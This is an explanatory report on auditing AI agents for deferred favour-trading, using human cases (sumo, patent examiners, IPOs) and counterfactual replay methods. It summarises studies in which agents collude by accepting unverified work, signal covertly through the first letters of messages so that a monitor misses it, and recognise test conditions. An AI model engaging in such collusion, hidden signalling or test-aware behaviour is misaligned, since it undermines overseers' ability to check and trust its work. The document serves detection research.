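Researchers have found signs of favors that people repaid months or years later, partly because they studied settings where such favors are easier to detect. In professional sumo wrestling, for example, one particular win is worth far more than the others, so anyone following a tournament can tell which wrestlers need a favor and when.

### Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

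In a top-level sumo tournament, each wrestler has 15 bouts. A wrestler who wins at least eight is sure to rise in the rankings, and one who wins fewer falls. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) reports that the eighth win moves a wrestler up about 11 places, compared with about three for any other win. One place was worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler who needs an eighth win therefore gains about $33,000 by winning, while an opponent who already has eight gives up about $10,000 by losing. In terms of the favor game from section two, the benefit is about three times the cost.

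Duggan and Levitt analyzed more than 32,000 sumo bouts from January 1989 to January 2000. If all bouts were even contests, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and the same share with eight, but 12.2 percent finished with seven and 26.0 percent with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win to reach eight got it about 25 percentage points more often than expected. Among wrestlers whose eighth win was still in doubt, the excess was about 15 points one day earlier, 11 points two days earlier and 5 points three days earlier.

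These figures can be used to estimate how many bouts the wrestlers fixed. If they fix a share r of the bouts and the rest are even, the wrestler who needs the win gets it with probability r + (1 − r)/2. A win rate of 75 percent would mean that they fixed half of these last-day bouts.

But a wrestler with more to gain may simply fight harder. To separate effort from fixing, Duggan and Levitt looked at what happened when the same two wrestlers met again, which in 74 percent of cases was within a year. Extra effort in one bout gives no reason for a poor result in the next, but a wrestler who owes a favor should lose. The table shows how the win rate of the wrestler who had needed the win differed from his usual rate against such opponents, in percentage points:

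| | All pairs | He won the bout he needed | He lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | −0.2 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| The bout he needed | +15.1 | – | – |
| Next meeting | −7.3 | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| Second meeting after | −0.2 | +3.1 | −6.1 |

Wrestlers who had won the bout they needed did about 10 points worse at the next meeting than at the meetings just before that bout, and then recovered. Those who had lost did about as badly at the next meeting as at the ones before and after it. We would expect this if only the winners had a favor to return.

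Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers gave back about two thirds of the extra wins in this way, which matches the 10-point drop among winners divided by the 15-point excess. For all pairs, the drop is seven points, so the share is closer to half. On either estimate, an opponent who threw a bout got back less than he gave up, so he presumably received something else too. There were rumors of cash payments, but Duggan and Levitt had no data on them.

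Former wrestlers publicly alleged match fixing in 1996 and around the end of 1999. In the three tournaments most exposed to the resulting press coverage, wrestlers who needed a win no longer had an advantage. The estimated advantage in those tournaments ranged from −6 to +1 points, compared with 12 to 16 points otherwise. Three tournaments are a small sample, and the difference was statistically significant in two of the three versions of the analysis. The advantage also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize and had his own reason to win.

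The evidence that wrestlers get less help at the end of their careers is weaker. A wrestler who is about to retire can't return a favor later, so opponents should be less willing to help him, as in section five's test of retiring legislators. Wrestlers who needed a win in their last year won two to four percentage points less often, but the standard errors were four to five points, so this could easily be chance. The number of times two wrestlers had met in the past year made no clear difference either, although Duggan and Levitt reported more wins between frequent opponents in the abstract of an earlier working paper.

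Some of the deals may have involved more than two people. Wrestlers live and train in groups called stables. If wrestlers who needed a win had won 10 percentage points more often in other bouts between two stables, a wrestler who needed a win in a bout between the same stables was about 3 percentage points more likely to get it. An auditor of AI agents may therefore need to add up favors between teams, because an agent's teammate could repay a favor that the agent owes.

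Duggan and Levitt also tested public accusations by two former wrestlers, who had named 29 others as corrupt and 14 as honest. When two of the accused met, the one who needed the win won 26 percentage points more often than usual. In bouts involving a wrestler described as honest, none of the estimated effects differed significantly from zero.

### Patent examiners and their future employers

Examiners at the US patent office decide whether to grant patents. Many leave to join the law firms that file applications, often for much higher pay, so a firm could repay a lenient examiner years later with a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million decisions from 2001 to 2015 to official lists of people licensed to file patent applications. The lists include each person's employer, so they show which examiners later joined which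 firms. The figures here come from the 2024 revision of this working paper.

Examiners approved applications from their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than those from other firms. The lower figure adjusts for how generous each examiner and how successful each firm was in general. For example, suppose the average approval rate is 63 percent, an examiner is 4 points more generous than average, and a firm's applications do 5 points better than average. We would expect the examiner to approve 72 percent of the firm's applications. If the examiner actually approves 81 percent, the unexplained leniency is 9 points.

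The office sends each application to a group that specializes in the technology and then assigns it within the group more or less at random, so examiners generally can't distort this comparison by picking easy applications from firms they want to join. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research showing that examiners specialize in certain technologies, but not in high-value or low-value applications. The future employer's applications should therefore be about as strong, on average, as the same firm's applications that go to other examiners in the group.

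Random assignment of applications doesn't make hiring random. An examiner might admire a firm's work, approve more of it for that reason, and later join the firm for the same reason. Or an examiner might happen to receive several good applications from a firm and decide that it would be a good place to work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked for patterns that these explanations would not easily produce:

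- **Nearby firms.** Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms with the same ZIP code (postal district) as their future employer, by 4.2 to 7.5 percentage points. These firms never hired them, but they were plausible employers for someone who wanted to work in that area.
- **The job market.** Leniency toward future employers averaged 16 points in years when private employment grew strongly and 7.4 points in weak years. An examiner's personal taste for a firm shouldn't depend on the state of the economy.
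- **Universities.** Examiners who later joined law firms approved more applications from firms near their old universities, where they were also more likely to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
- **Quality.** Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents. If these examiners had approved more applications only because the inventions were better, we would expect more citations.

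Together with random assignment, these results suggest that the prospect of a job caused at least some of the leniency. They don't show that anyone made a deal. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern, because examiners may avoid annoying people they hope to work for. They also cite contrary evidence from other regulators. Research on bank examiners has tended not to find such favoritism, and law firms that defend companies against the US financial regulator have tended to hire its harsher lawyers.

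Leniency like that shown toward nearby firms would be easy to miss in an audit of agents. If B approves weak requests from several agents that might later recommend it for a bigger role, most of those favors may never bring a reward. An auditor who examined only completed exchanges would see a small part of B's leniency.

### Investors who pay in commissions

When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), the bank running the sale recommends which investors should get them. The shares often immediately trade above the offer price, so investors who get them can make a quick profit. These investors can return the favor through the commissions they pay the bank for handling their other trades.

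Recipients of favors sometimes repay them quickly. *Do Today's Trades Affect Tomorrow's IPO Allocations* (2006) describes the US financial regulator's 2002 settlement with the bank Credit Suisse First Boston. Clients that got sought-after shares had used inflated commissions to pay the bank up to 65 percent of their profits within a few days. Some paid as much as $3.00 a share for trades when the usual commission was 6 cents.

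Payments that investors spread over a year are much harder to spot. Reuter (2005), in *Are IPO Allocations for Sale?*, compared the commissions that mutual funds paid between 1996 and 1999 with their reported holdings of newly issued shares. Funds that paid a bank more also held more of the shares that bank sold, but only if those shares had not fallen on their first day. Reuter attributed this to business relationships. In a conference discussion, *Purchasing IPOs with commissions* (Reuter, 2007), he acknowledged that holdings are only an indirect measure of allocations, and that his data couldn't distinguish payments made before an offering from those made afterward.

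In *Purchasing IPOs with Commissions*, Goldstein, Irvine and Puckett (2011) found that institutional investors paid higher commissions per share and made more round-trip trades, in which an investor buys and sells the same shares, leaving its holdings unchanged. Such trades generate commissions even when the investor has no other reason to trade. But the researchers didn't have the banks' IPO allocation records, so they could directly observe only the investors' side of the exchange.

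The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had the power to demand records of both sides of the exchange. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Suntheim, 2018) used the records the regulator collected from banks on 220 initial public offerings (IPOs) between 2010 and 2015. According to the study's 2017 manuscript, investors paid the banks an average of $37 billion a year for all services, while the banks earned only $437 million a year in fees for running IPOs. The banks therefore had much more to gain from keeping investors happy than from any one company selling shares.

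Jenkinson and colleagues scored each investor by dividing the fraction of its request that it received by the fraction of all requested shares that were available. If investors ask for four times as many shares as are available, someone who asks for 4,000 and gets 1,000 has a score of 1. The average score was 0.78. Investors in the top quarter by payments to the bank scored 0.51 higher than those who paid it nothing, after adjusting for the size and type of their bids, their attendance at meetings and other characteristics. In the example, this would be another 510 shares.

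Good customers might deserve better allocations because they give the bank useful information about what the shares are worth. Investors who gave such information did get more shares. Setting a price limit and attending a meeting during the sale together raised an investor's score by 0.30. To rule out other differences between investors, Jenkinson and colleagues compared the same investor's allocations in different IPOs run by the same bank. The investor still got more in IPOs where it ranked higher among bidders by payments to the bank. This effect was smaller than in the main comparison, but a generally close relationship between investor and bank can't explain it.

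The banks' rules banned the practice, and most banks told the regulator that their wider business with investors had little or no influence on allocations. Investors were more likely to think it did. When Jenkinson and colleagues analyzed the nine most active banks separately, they found a clear link between that business and allocations at seven banks, a weak link at one and none at the other. Some companies had hired an independent adviser to help with the sale, including the choice of investors, but hiring one did not significantly weaken the link.

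### Regular clients and occasional buyers

The evidence from IPOs is less clear about who paid first. An investor's payments in the year before an offering predicted its share allocation about as well as payments in the same year, and payments in later years predicted it almost as well. Jenkinson and colleagues point out that investors with long relationships pay their banks fairly steady amounts, so the exact year makes little difference. *Using Brokerage Commissions to Secure IPO Allocations* (2010) finds that investors who paid more commission received more shares in a later offering, but a regular client would also have paid a lot of commission before the offering.

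A regular client may never need to make a special payment, because the bank can expect its commissions to continue. An occasional client must offer something extra, perhaps through the unusual trades that Goldstein and colleagues observed. If agents behave similarly, an auditor looking for sudden large transfers would more likely catch A when it first starts buying approvals than after several years of steady lending.

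The 2010 study found no sign that banks favored long-term shareholders, who are not the same as regular clients. In an earlier version of their study, Jenkinson and colleagues also found no evidence that banks gave fewer shares to investors who sold soon after an offering. Investors who bid in only one offering during the period received more than otherwise similar bidders, possibly because they were friends or family of the company's owners.

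### What made the favors detectable

The three cases depended on different features, several of which are easier to arrange for AI agents than for people:

| What helped | Human example | What an operator of AI agents has or could create |
|---|---|---|
| A known moment when a favor is worth most | The eighth win in sumo | Logs may already show deadlines, pass marks and budget limits. |
| A known next meeting | The next bout between the same wrestlers | Logs show B's next decision about A, and a scheduler can guarantee one. |
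| Random assignment | Patent applications within a specialist group | The operator can assign requests to reviewers at random. |
| Outside changes in the value or risk of a favor | Press coverage in sumo, hiring cycles for examiners | The operator can vary budgets or announce extra checks in randomly chosen weeks. |
| Records of both sides | Lists of patent lawyers' employers, banks' allocation records | The operator has these for its own agents if it logs all transfers and keeps the logs. |

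Checking only the pair's next meeting avoids the long windows that weakened the tests in section seven. Duggan and Levitt needed to check only one later bout for each favor, instead of every bout over the following months. An auditor could similarly check only B's next borderline decision about A after each loan.

Suppose B normally approves 40 percent of A's borderline requests, and A makes 20 loans, each followed by a different request. Without an arrangement, we expect B to approve eight of those requests, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 2.2. If B repays half of the loans by approving the next request whatever its quality, we expect 14 approvals, so z is about 2.7. With a ninety-day window, z was only 1.1 even when B repaid every loan. Because we count only the next request after each loan, the number of days between them no longer matters, but we will miss the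 repayment if B waits a few requests before repaying.

Random assignment weakens this test somewhat. If the operator spreads A's requests over ten reviewers, B sees only a tenth of them, so the auditor has less data on the pair. Random assignment also makes a bargain harder to sustain, because agents that rarely get a chance to help each other have to be more patient (see section two).

Duggan and Levitt suggest removing the special value of the eighth win so that sumo wrestlers have less reason to fix bouts. An operator could likewise give partial budgets to requests just below the pass mark instead of refusing them. Agents would then gain less from trading favors, but the auditor would lose the sharp threshold, where favors are easiest to detect.

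Announcing extra checks in randomly chosen weeks would imitate the press coverage of sumo. If B became stricter with A in those weeks but not with other agents, that would suggest B knew its usual leniency was improper. The auditor should also check the weeks that follow, because B might have postponed its repayments.

An operator could also ask insiders for tips, since former wrestlers' public accusations in sumo were consistent with the match results. If other agents or employees name five suspicious pairs out of 2,450, the auditor needs to correct for five tests rather than 2,450. The auditor should then test those pairs on records the accusers did not use.

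Good records can't replace the other conditions. Jenkinson and colleagues had records of both sides of the exchange, but without random assignment or a single decisive moment, they could not tell whether payments led to allocations or the reverse. Records are also harder to get when A and B belong to different companies. One company may have the record of the loan and the other the record of the approval, so an auditor would need access to both, through a shared platform, a contract or a regulator that can demand the logs. Both companies would also have to keep their logs for longer than the agents might wait to repay.

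## Testing agents by replaying and altering their history

An auditor can estimate whether an AI agent would have acted the same way if it had owed the other agent nothing. An agent's actions depend on its model, its instructions and the history it reads before acting, and a company that runs the agent can save all three. The auditor can then restart the agent hundreds of times from the point just before it acted, with the history unchanged or with one detail altered. Each restart is called a replay.

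In the running example, A lends B 100 credits on day 1 and B approves a borderline request of A's on day 24. The auditor restores B's history to the moment before that approval. In half of the replays, the history includes the loan. In the other half, the auditor has removed it. The effect of the loan is

effect = (approval rate with the loan in the history) − (approval rate with the loan removed)

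*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the same definition for any event in an agent's history: the outcome with the event minus the outcome after deleting it and rerunning the agent from that point.

This comparison tests whether B would have approved the request if A had kept its credits. It needs no base rate, and a long delay doesn't weaken it the way it weakens a timing test. B's other approvals between day 1 and day 24 are in both versions of the history, so they cancel out.

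### How many replays the auditor needs

AI models choose their words partly at random, so B may approve the request in one replay and refuse it in the next. To detect a difference between approval rates p₁ and p₂ with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, the number of replays needed in each arm (each version of the history) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

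For 60 and 50 percent, this gives about 385 replays in each arm.

| Approval rate with the loan | Approval rate without it | Replays in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 17 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 60% | 50% | 385 |
| 55% | 50% | about 1,560 |

B might need years to decide 385 borderline requests from A, but a company could run 385 replays of one request in an afternoon. The result would apply only to that request, so the auditor has to replay many different loans to find out whether A's loans generally make B more likely to approve its requests.

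Suppose the auditor replays 20 loans, 20 times each per arm, and the true effect varies from loan to loan with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The estimated average effect has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Increasing the replays to 1,000 per arm for each loan would reduce it only to about 4.5 points, because only more loans can average out the differences between them.

### Comparing with an unedited replay

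The auditor should compare the edited replays with unedited replays, not with what B originally did. Suppose B approves a request 60 percent of the time, with or without the loan. The auditor chose this case because B had approved it, so the original record shows one approval out of one. Comparing that with 60 percent in the edited replays would suggest that the loan raised B's approval rate by 40 percentage points, when it had no effect.

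A model can answer the same prompt differently even when its temperature (the usual control for randomness) is set to zero. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), researchers saved 30 games between AI agents at the start of each day of play and replayed them with one speaker's language rewritten. To account for the model's randomness, they also ran replays with no rewriting. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a similar control as a placebo. Researchers restart the agent at the same step with its own original action to measure how much of a change comes from restarting alone.

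A restored agent may also differ from the original in ways the auditor can't see. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states from AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. A fixed program chose the actions, so no model added randomness. The benchmark's tools failed at random, either 5 or 20 percent of the time.

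Copies restored from the same saved state matched one another in all 24 cases, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases at the lower tool failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The saved files left out the position of the random number generator that decided when tools failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched the original. An auditor who only checked that the replays matched one another would have missed the error.

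Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that not every test needs an exact copy. In their experiment, the final scores never differed, even when the steps did. To measure an approval rate, the auditor needs restored agents that approve as often as the original would. The auditor can check this by saving B while it is working, letting it continue, and comparing its later decisions with those of replays restored from that save.

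### Deleting a transfer

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) tests which documents matter to an AI search agent. It removes one of the ten documents shown at a given step and replays the search from there, keeping everything before that step unchanged.

Deleting a loan is harder because a loan leaves traces. If the auditor removes the entry from B's notes but not the 100 credits from its account, B has credits that its history can't explain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two ways to proceed:

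- The auditor can change the history and the account together. The replay then starts on day 24 and measures how B responds to the loan, given everything else that happened.
- The auditor can restart both agents on day 1 with the loan blocked and run all 23 days again. This captures indirect effects too, such as work that B could do only with A's credits. But the two versions will drift apart for many reasons, so the auditor needs more replays.

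The second method also gives a more natural history, because B writes its own notes about a month without the loan.

An auditor who deletes only one loan can miss a real arrangement if the agents keep a running balance. Suppose A and B each started with two chips, as in section two, so B approves A's requests unless A's favor balance has fallen to −2. If the balance is +1, deleting one loan lowers it to 0 and B still approves. In the long run, the balance is equally often at each level from −2 to +2, so deleting one loan would change only one in four of B's approvals. The auditor should also try deleting two, three or four loans. An approval rate that stays level and then suddenly drops as more loans are deleted would suggest a limit on the balance.

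The auditor can also add to the history a loan that never happened. If B then approves more requests, it responds to loans whether or not A meant them as payment. Invented records can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an earlier experiment in which one model's cooperation rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent after researchers replaced most of an 80-round history with invented rounds of cooperation.

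### Changing the partner, the memory or the future

Even if the loan had an effect, the auditor still doesn't know why. B might expect more favors from A, be grateful to A, or have learned from past dealings that such requests are fine. Other changes to the history can help to separate these explanations:

| Why B approves A's weak requests | Delete the loans | Send the same request from a new agent | Hide who sent it | Erase B's memory | Announce that the relationship is ending |
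|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It expects more favors from A | Fewer approvals | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| It is grateful to A | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
| It has learned to be lenient | No change | No change | No change | Fewer | No change |
| It likes requests of this kind | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

**Replacing the partner** tests whether B's leniency is specific to A. The newcomer should send the same request A sent, because a different request might deserve a different answer. B also has to know the sender is new. Even then, if B trades favors, it might approve the newcomer's first request in order to start an exchange.

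**Hiding the partner's identity** leaves the loans in B's history but prevents B from knowing whether A sent the request. In *SODE* (2026), five AI agents play repeated games and see totals of past choices but not who made them, so no agent can build a record of a particular partner. In real work, the project or the style of the request may still reveal the sender when the name is hidden.

The auditor can also keep the loan but change the lender, editing B's history so that the 100 credits came from agent C. B is then just as well off but owes A nothing. If B then approves fewer of A's requests, it was responding to A's generosity and not just to having more credits.

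**Erasing memory** removes both a debt and a learned habit, so it can't distinguish them. It can separate both from the model's own preferences, as the new copy of B did in section five. It also shortens the history, which alone may change an agent's behavior. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared early and later training stages of seven small open-weight model families in repeated games. After the later stages, models cooperated about 8 to 11 percentage points less on average when they could see forty past rounds instead of two. The auditor can keep the history the same length by replacing the deleted notes with equally long notes about something unrelated.

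**Announcing the end** of the relationship is the only change in the table that separates a bargain from gratitude. Section five described this test on working agents, where one pair makes too few decisions in 30 days for the test. With replays, the auditor can give B the announcement in 385 copies of the same history and withhold it in another 385. In a third group, the auditor could tell B that its dealings with some other agent are ending, to check whether any such news makes B more cautious.

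### Do models respond to an ending?

The last test works only if B's model considers the future, and models differ greatly in this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports on 25 models that played ten-round cooperation games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first round and stayed above 54 percent through the ninth, then stopped cooperating completely in the tenth. Other models still cooperated most of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish them for being selfish.

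Smaller studies disagree just as much. Cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of the games in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025). In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a medium-sized model contributed more when the game had no fixed end. But it kept contributing in the last round at all but one of the temperatures tested, even when the prompt identified that round as the last. The model seemed to react to the general description of the game without working out what the end implied.

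Most of these models were told from the start when the game would end. Liu and colleagues came closer to the auditor's test by giving models the same record of past rounds but different instructions about the future. The models chose differently when told the round was final than when told further dealings were possible.

Before relying on an announcement, the auditor should therefore test it on a copy of B known to trade favors, for example one instructed to do so. If this copy keeps approving weak requests after the announcement, the fact that the real B also keeps approving them is no evidence of innocence.

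### Two agents that kept accepting each other's work

*Sticky Collusion*, by Joshua Cahyono, reports the most complete replay experiment on agents that judge each other leniently. It tests three models (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). In each episode, two copies of a model each check a piece of code for bugs, then judge each other's work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of the partner's actions. The log has at least 2,000 characters, but the agents can send only two messages of 200 characters each, so an agent that follows the rules must reject everything.

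But the agents earn points for correct verdicts, and the work is usually good, so accepting it usually earns points. Many pairs came to accept each other's work without the log, though pairs that never received a reward never did. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted the other's work this way.

Cahyono saved each pair's history at its second collusive episode, with 15 histories from each model, or 45 in all. He then restarted every history under different conditions and usually let it run for five more episodes. The whole study had 1,325 runs. Because every condition started from the same histories, he could compare each pair with itself. The table shows the share of episodes after the restart in which both agents accepted:

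| Change at the restart | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
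| Rewards stop, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Rewards stop, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed a reward to start colluding but not to continue. Telling DeepSeek and Gemini that rewards had stopped made little difference. GPT's rate fell, but only in 8 of its 15 histories, which could be chance (p = 0.11). The audit message lowered GPT's rate in all 15.

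Deleting the agents' entire memory ended the collusion in every history, but deleting one part usually didn't. GPT agents relied on past messages and on the reasons given for verdicts, while DeepSeek agents kept colluding whichever single part was deleted. In a small follow-up with five GPT histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

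Cahyono also erased the memory of only one agent, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. With rewards stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so no episode was collusive. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted the newcomer's work in 73 percent of its verdicts when the model was GPT, 99 percent when it was DeepSeek and 56 percent when it was Gemini.

When rewards continued, collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again, even when both agents were new. Collusion also formed again in 69 of 90 runs in which a newcomer ran on a different model.

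Once a repaired channel let the agents send complete logs, collusion ended immediately. Cahyono planted faulty work in 45 episodes for each model. The agents that had been colluding accepted it twice with Gemini and never with the other two models.

### Habit or debt?

If an agent stays lenient after its partner is replaced, its leniency is a learned habit, not repayment of a debt to the old partner. But in most of Cahyono's runs, the new partner took over the old one's name and nobody told the other agent, so it could have believed it was still dealing with its old partner.

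The best evidence comes from a version in which GPT agents read a notice that their partner was new and remembered nothing of their earlier episodes. They accepted unverified work in 106 of 146 verdicts, compared with 107 of 146 without the notice, and never mentioned the new partner in their reasons. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough, regardless of who wrote it.

In another GPT test, one agent appealed directly to reciprocity. It admitted that its work might be wrong and added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." Agents with a history of collusion agreed in only 2 of 27 cases. They never lied to an auditor to protect their partner, even though a truthful answer lost the partner 10 points. These tests gave no sign that the agents felt they owed each other anything, though they covered only ten histories of one model.

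The experiment leaves open whether agents can owe favors. Accepting good work usually earned points for both agents, so it wasn't a favor as defined in section one, where the giver loses something. The agents also had no reason to wait for repayment.

For an auditor, the experiment is mainly useful as a way to test whether an agent's leniency depends on its partner, and as a warning that it may not. Suppose B approves 60 percent of A's borderline requests and 58 percent of the same requests from an agent it knows is new, while a copy of B without notes approves 40 percent. In that case, most of B's leniency is a habit, and the company would gain little by replacing A. If B instead approves only 42 percent of the newcomer's requests, its leniency depends on A.

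A drop in acceptance rate after a change of partner can also have an innocent cause. GPT and Gemini agents accepted less often with a newcomer than with their old partner, but the newcomer was rejecting all of their work, and they may have been reacting to that. The auditor should therefore look at B's first decision after the change, before the newcomer has acted.

An auditor can also test whether B approves A's weak requests because it can't check them properly. If so, B should stop once it has clear evidence that a request is weak. If B sees that evidence and still approves A's request, but rejects the same request from other agents, lack of information is a poor explanation.

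### Putting an outsider in the partner's place

Some changes to a history would affect any agent that read it. For example, a request might look more reasonable after a loan because the loan shows that A manages its budget well. To control for this, the auditor can give the same two histories to an agent that has no relationship with A.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) used such a comparison to look for secret codes. In a simulated market, the first letter of one seller's messages told a second seller whether to hold its price or lower it. Denamganaï reworded the messages without changing their meaning and replayed the second seller's decisions, then did the same with an outsider. The outsider was a new copy of the second seller's model, with the same role and public information but without the second seller's private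 instructions and notes.

The rewording changed the partner's decisions but not the outsider's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between their reactions was 0.59 in markets with a code and close to zero in those without one. An AI monitor that read only the first seller's messages never reported collusion. The replays were fairly faithful. In the unedited ones, the most common decision matched the original in 84 percent of cases in the earlier markets and 92 percent in the later ones.

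This test is simpler to run than a full restart because the auditor edits only the text an agent read before one decision. The evidence for it comes from one model, one kind of market, and a code the researcher supplied. The test also detects private signals, but a favor may not need one.

An auditor of favors could use the same comparison with a loan in place of a code:

effect specific to B = (B's approval rate with the loan − without it) − (outsider's approval rate with the loan − without it)

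If B approves 60 percent with the loan and 50 percent without it, and the outsider approves 53 and 50 percent, the effect specific to B is 7 points. Random variation in the outsider's approvals makes this estimate less precise. To detect a difference of 10 points, the auditor would need about 780 replays in each of the four groups, compared with 385 in each of two groups if the outsider were left out.

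### Measuring what the group lost

A transfer can change a decision without doing any harm. To find out whether a group of agents suffers when some of its members cooperate privately, Nakamura and colleagues compare the group's result with what it would have achieved otherwise:

loss = (group's score under normal operation) − (group's score with the suspected agents' choices)

They also calculate how much each agent could have gained by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the suspected agents missed out on much less than the others, the outcome favored them.

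In the running example, B might give its last 100 credits to a request from A that is worth 40 points to the company, when a request from agent C is worth 100. The company would lose 60 points. An auditor could add up such losses to see how much an arrangement has hurt the company, or find that B's approvals of A's requests did no harm.

Nakamura and colleagues used these measures to test 19 models in simulated hospitals, software teams and meeting schedules. When two agents with ordinary instructions received a private channel, their advantage over the others increased in 11 of the 19 models. This alone is weak evidence, because at least 11 models would show an increase about a third of the time even if the channel had no effect. When the instructions also told the two agents to maximize their joint reward, the advantage increased in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1 percent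 of the time.

The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. An AI judge that read the messages found a marked increase in signs of collusion in only two models under ordinary instructions. Some agents also planned in their messages to collude but then didn't.

These calculations were easy for the single-step tasks mentioned in section seven because each task had a known scoring rule. The researchers could work out what another choice would have achieved without running the agents again. For longer tasks, they suggest using simulation to estimate what the alternatives would have achieved. To do this for deferred favors, an auditor would have to replay weeks of work and have a reliable way to score it.

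### When agents notice the test

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test record as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time. The newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models act differently when they recognize a test.

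A replay has an advantage here because most of B's history is real. The edited parts are a weak point, especially if the auditor changes B's own words. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) edited a model's earlier answers to include statements that contradicted its preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9 to 35 percent of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned an answer of its own. With the most effective questioning, it recognized 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning.

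Models also often returned to their usual preferences without reporting anything odd. This matters more for the auditor, since the replay will understate the effect of the loan if B ignores an edited note because it doesn't fit B's other views.

Models were more likely to recognize an insertion when its style didn't match, so the auditor should edit the credit ledger or A's messages where possible and let B write its own notes. Software can also leave traces. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a program that reloaded saved conversations had added hidden tags, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the text. The auditor should run unedited replays through the same software so that any such traces appear in both arms.

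An auditor can check how noticeable an edit is by showing another model the original and edited histories and asking which is real. If the model is right only about half the time, the edit is probably hard to spot. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used a similar method, in which a judge compared re-created tasks with the real records they came from. The UK's AI Security Institute also searches agents' reasoning for mentions of being tested, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), though an agent may suspect a test without writing it down.

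### When part of the exchange is out of reach

An auditor can replay only the agents the company controls. If A belongs to another company, the auditor can keep A's recorded messages fixed and replay B's next decision, but can't know how A would have responded if B had acted differently. The auditor could simulate A, but the result would then depend on how well the simulation matches the real agent. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty with physical systems, where researchers must first build a digital version of the situation and should label the result as coming from that version. The auditor may be unable to replay even B if its developer has withdrawn the model version that made the decision.

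The debt may also be stored somewhere the auditor hasn't looked. B might have recorded it in a shared document or a code comment, or A might keep track of favors and remind B when one is due. Erasing B's notes would then leave the arrangement intact, and B's unchanged approvals would look like a preference of the model. In *Sticky Collusion*, for example, collusion continued in eight of nine cases after Cahyono removed one part of the agents' memory.

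To reduce this risk, the auditor can list everything B read before the decision, including files and messages from other agents, and remove every mention of the favor. If the approval rate falls only after the auditor removes the last mention, the location of that mention also shows where the agents kept their record of the favor.

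## When the evidence is strong enough to act on

The 50 agents from section seven form 2,450 ordered pairs. Suppose about 1 percent of the pairs have an arrangement, and the auditor's test flags 80 percent of these pairs and 5 percent of the innocent ones. The table shows how many flags to expect, and what happens if the auditor follows up with a second and third test that are equally accurate and independent of the first.

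| | All pairs | Flags after one test | After two tests | After three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with an arrangement | 24.5 | 19.6 | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Innocent pairs | 2,425.5 | 121.3 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| Share of flags that are right | – | 14% | 72% | 98% |

After one test, only about one flag in seven is right. The test is wrong about just 5 percent of innocent pairs, but there are 99 innocent pairs for every guilty one. Each flag multiplies the odds of an arrangement by 0.80/0.05, or 16, so after k flags the odds are

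(1/99) × 16^k

The second test helps this much only if an innocent pair that fails the first test is no more likely than any other innocent pair to fail the second. Two timing tests that rely on the same mistaken base rate don't meet this condition. If the second test again flagged half of the 121 innocent pairs, the list would contain about 16 guilty pairs and 61 innocent ones, so only about one in five of the listed pairs would be guilty. A replay experiment is a better second test because it doesn't rely on that base rate.

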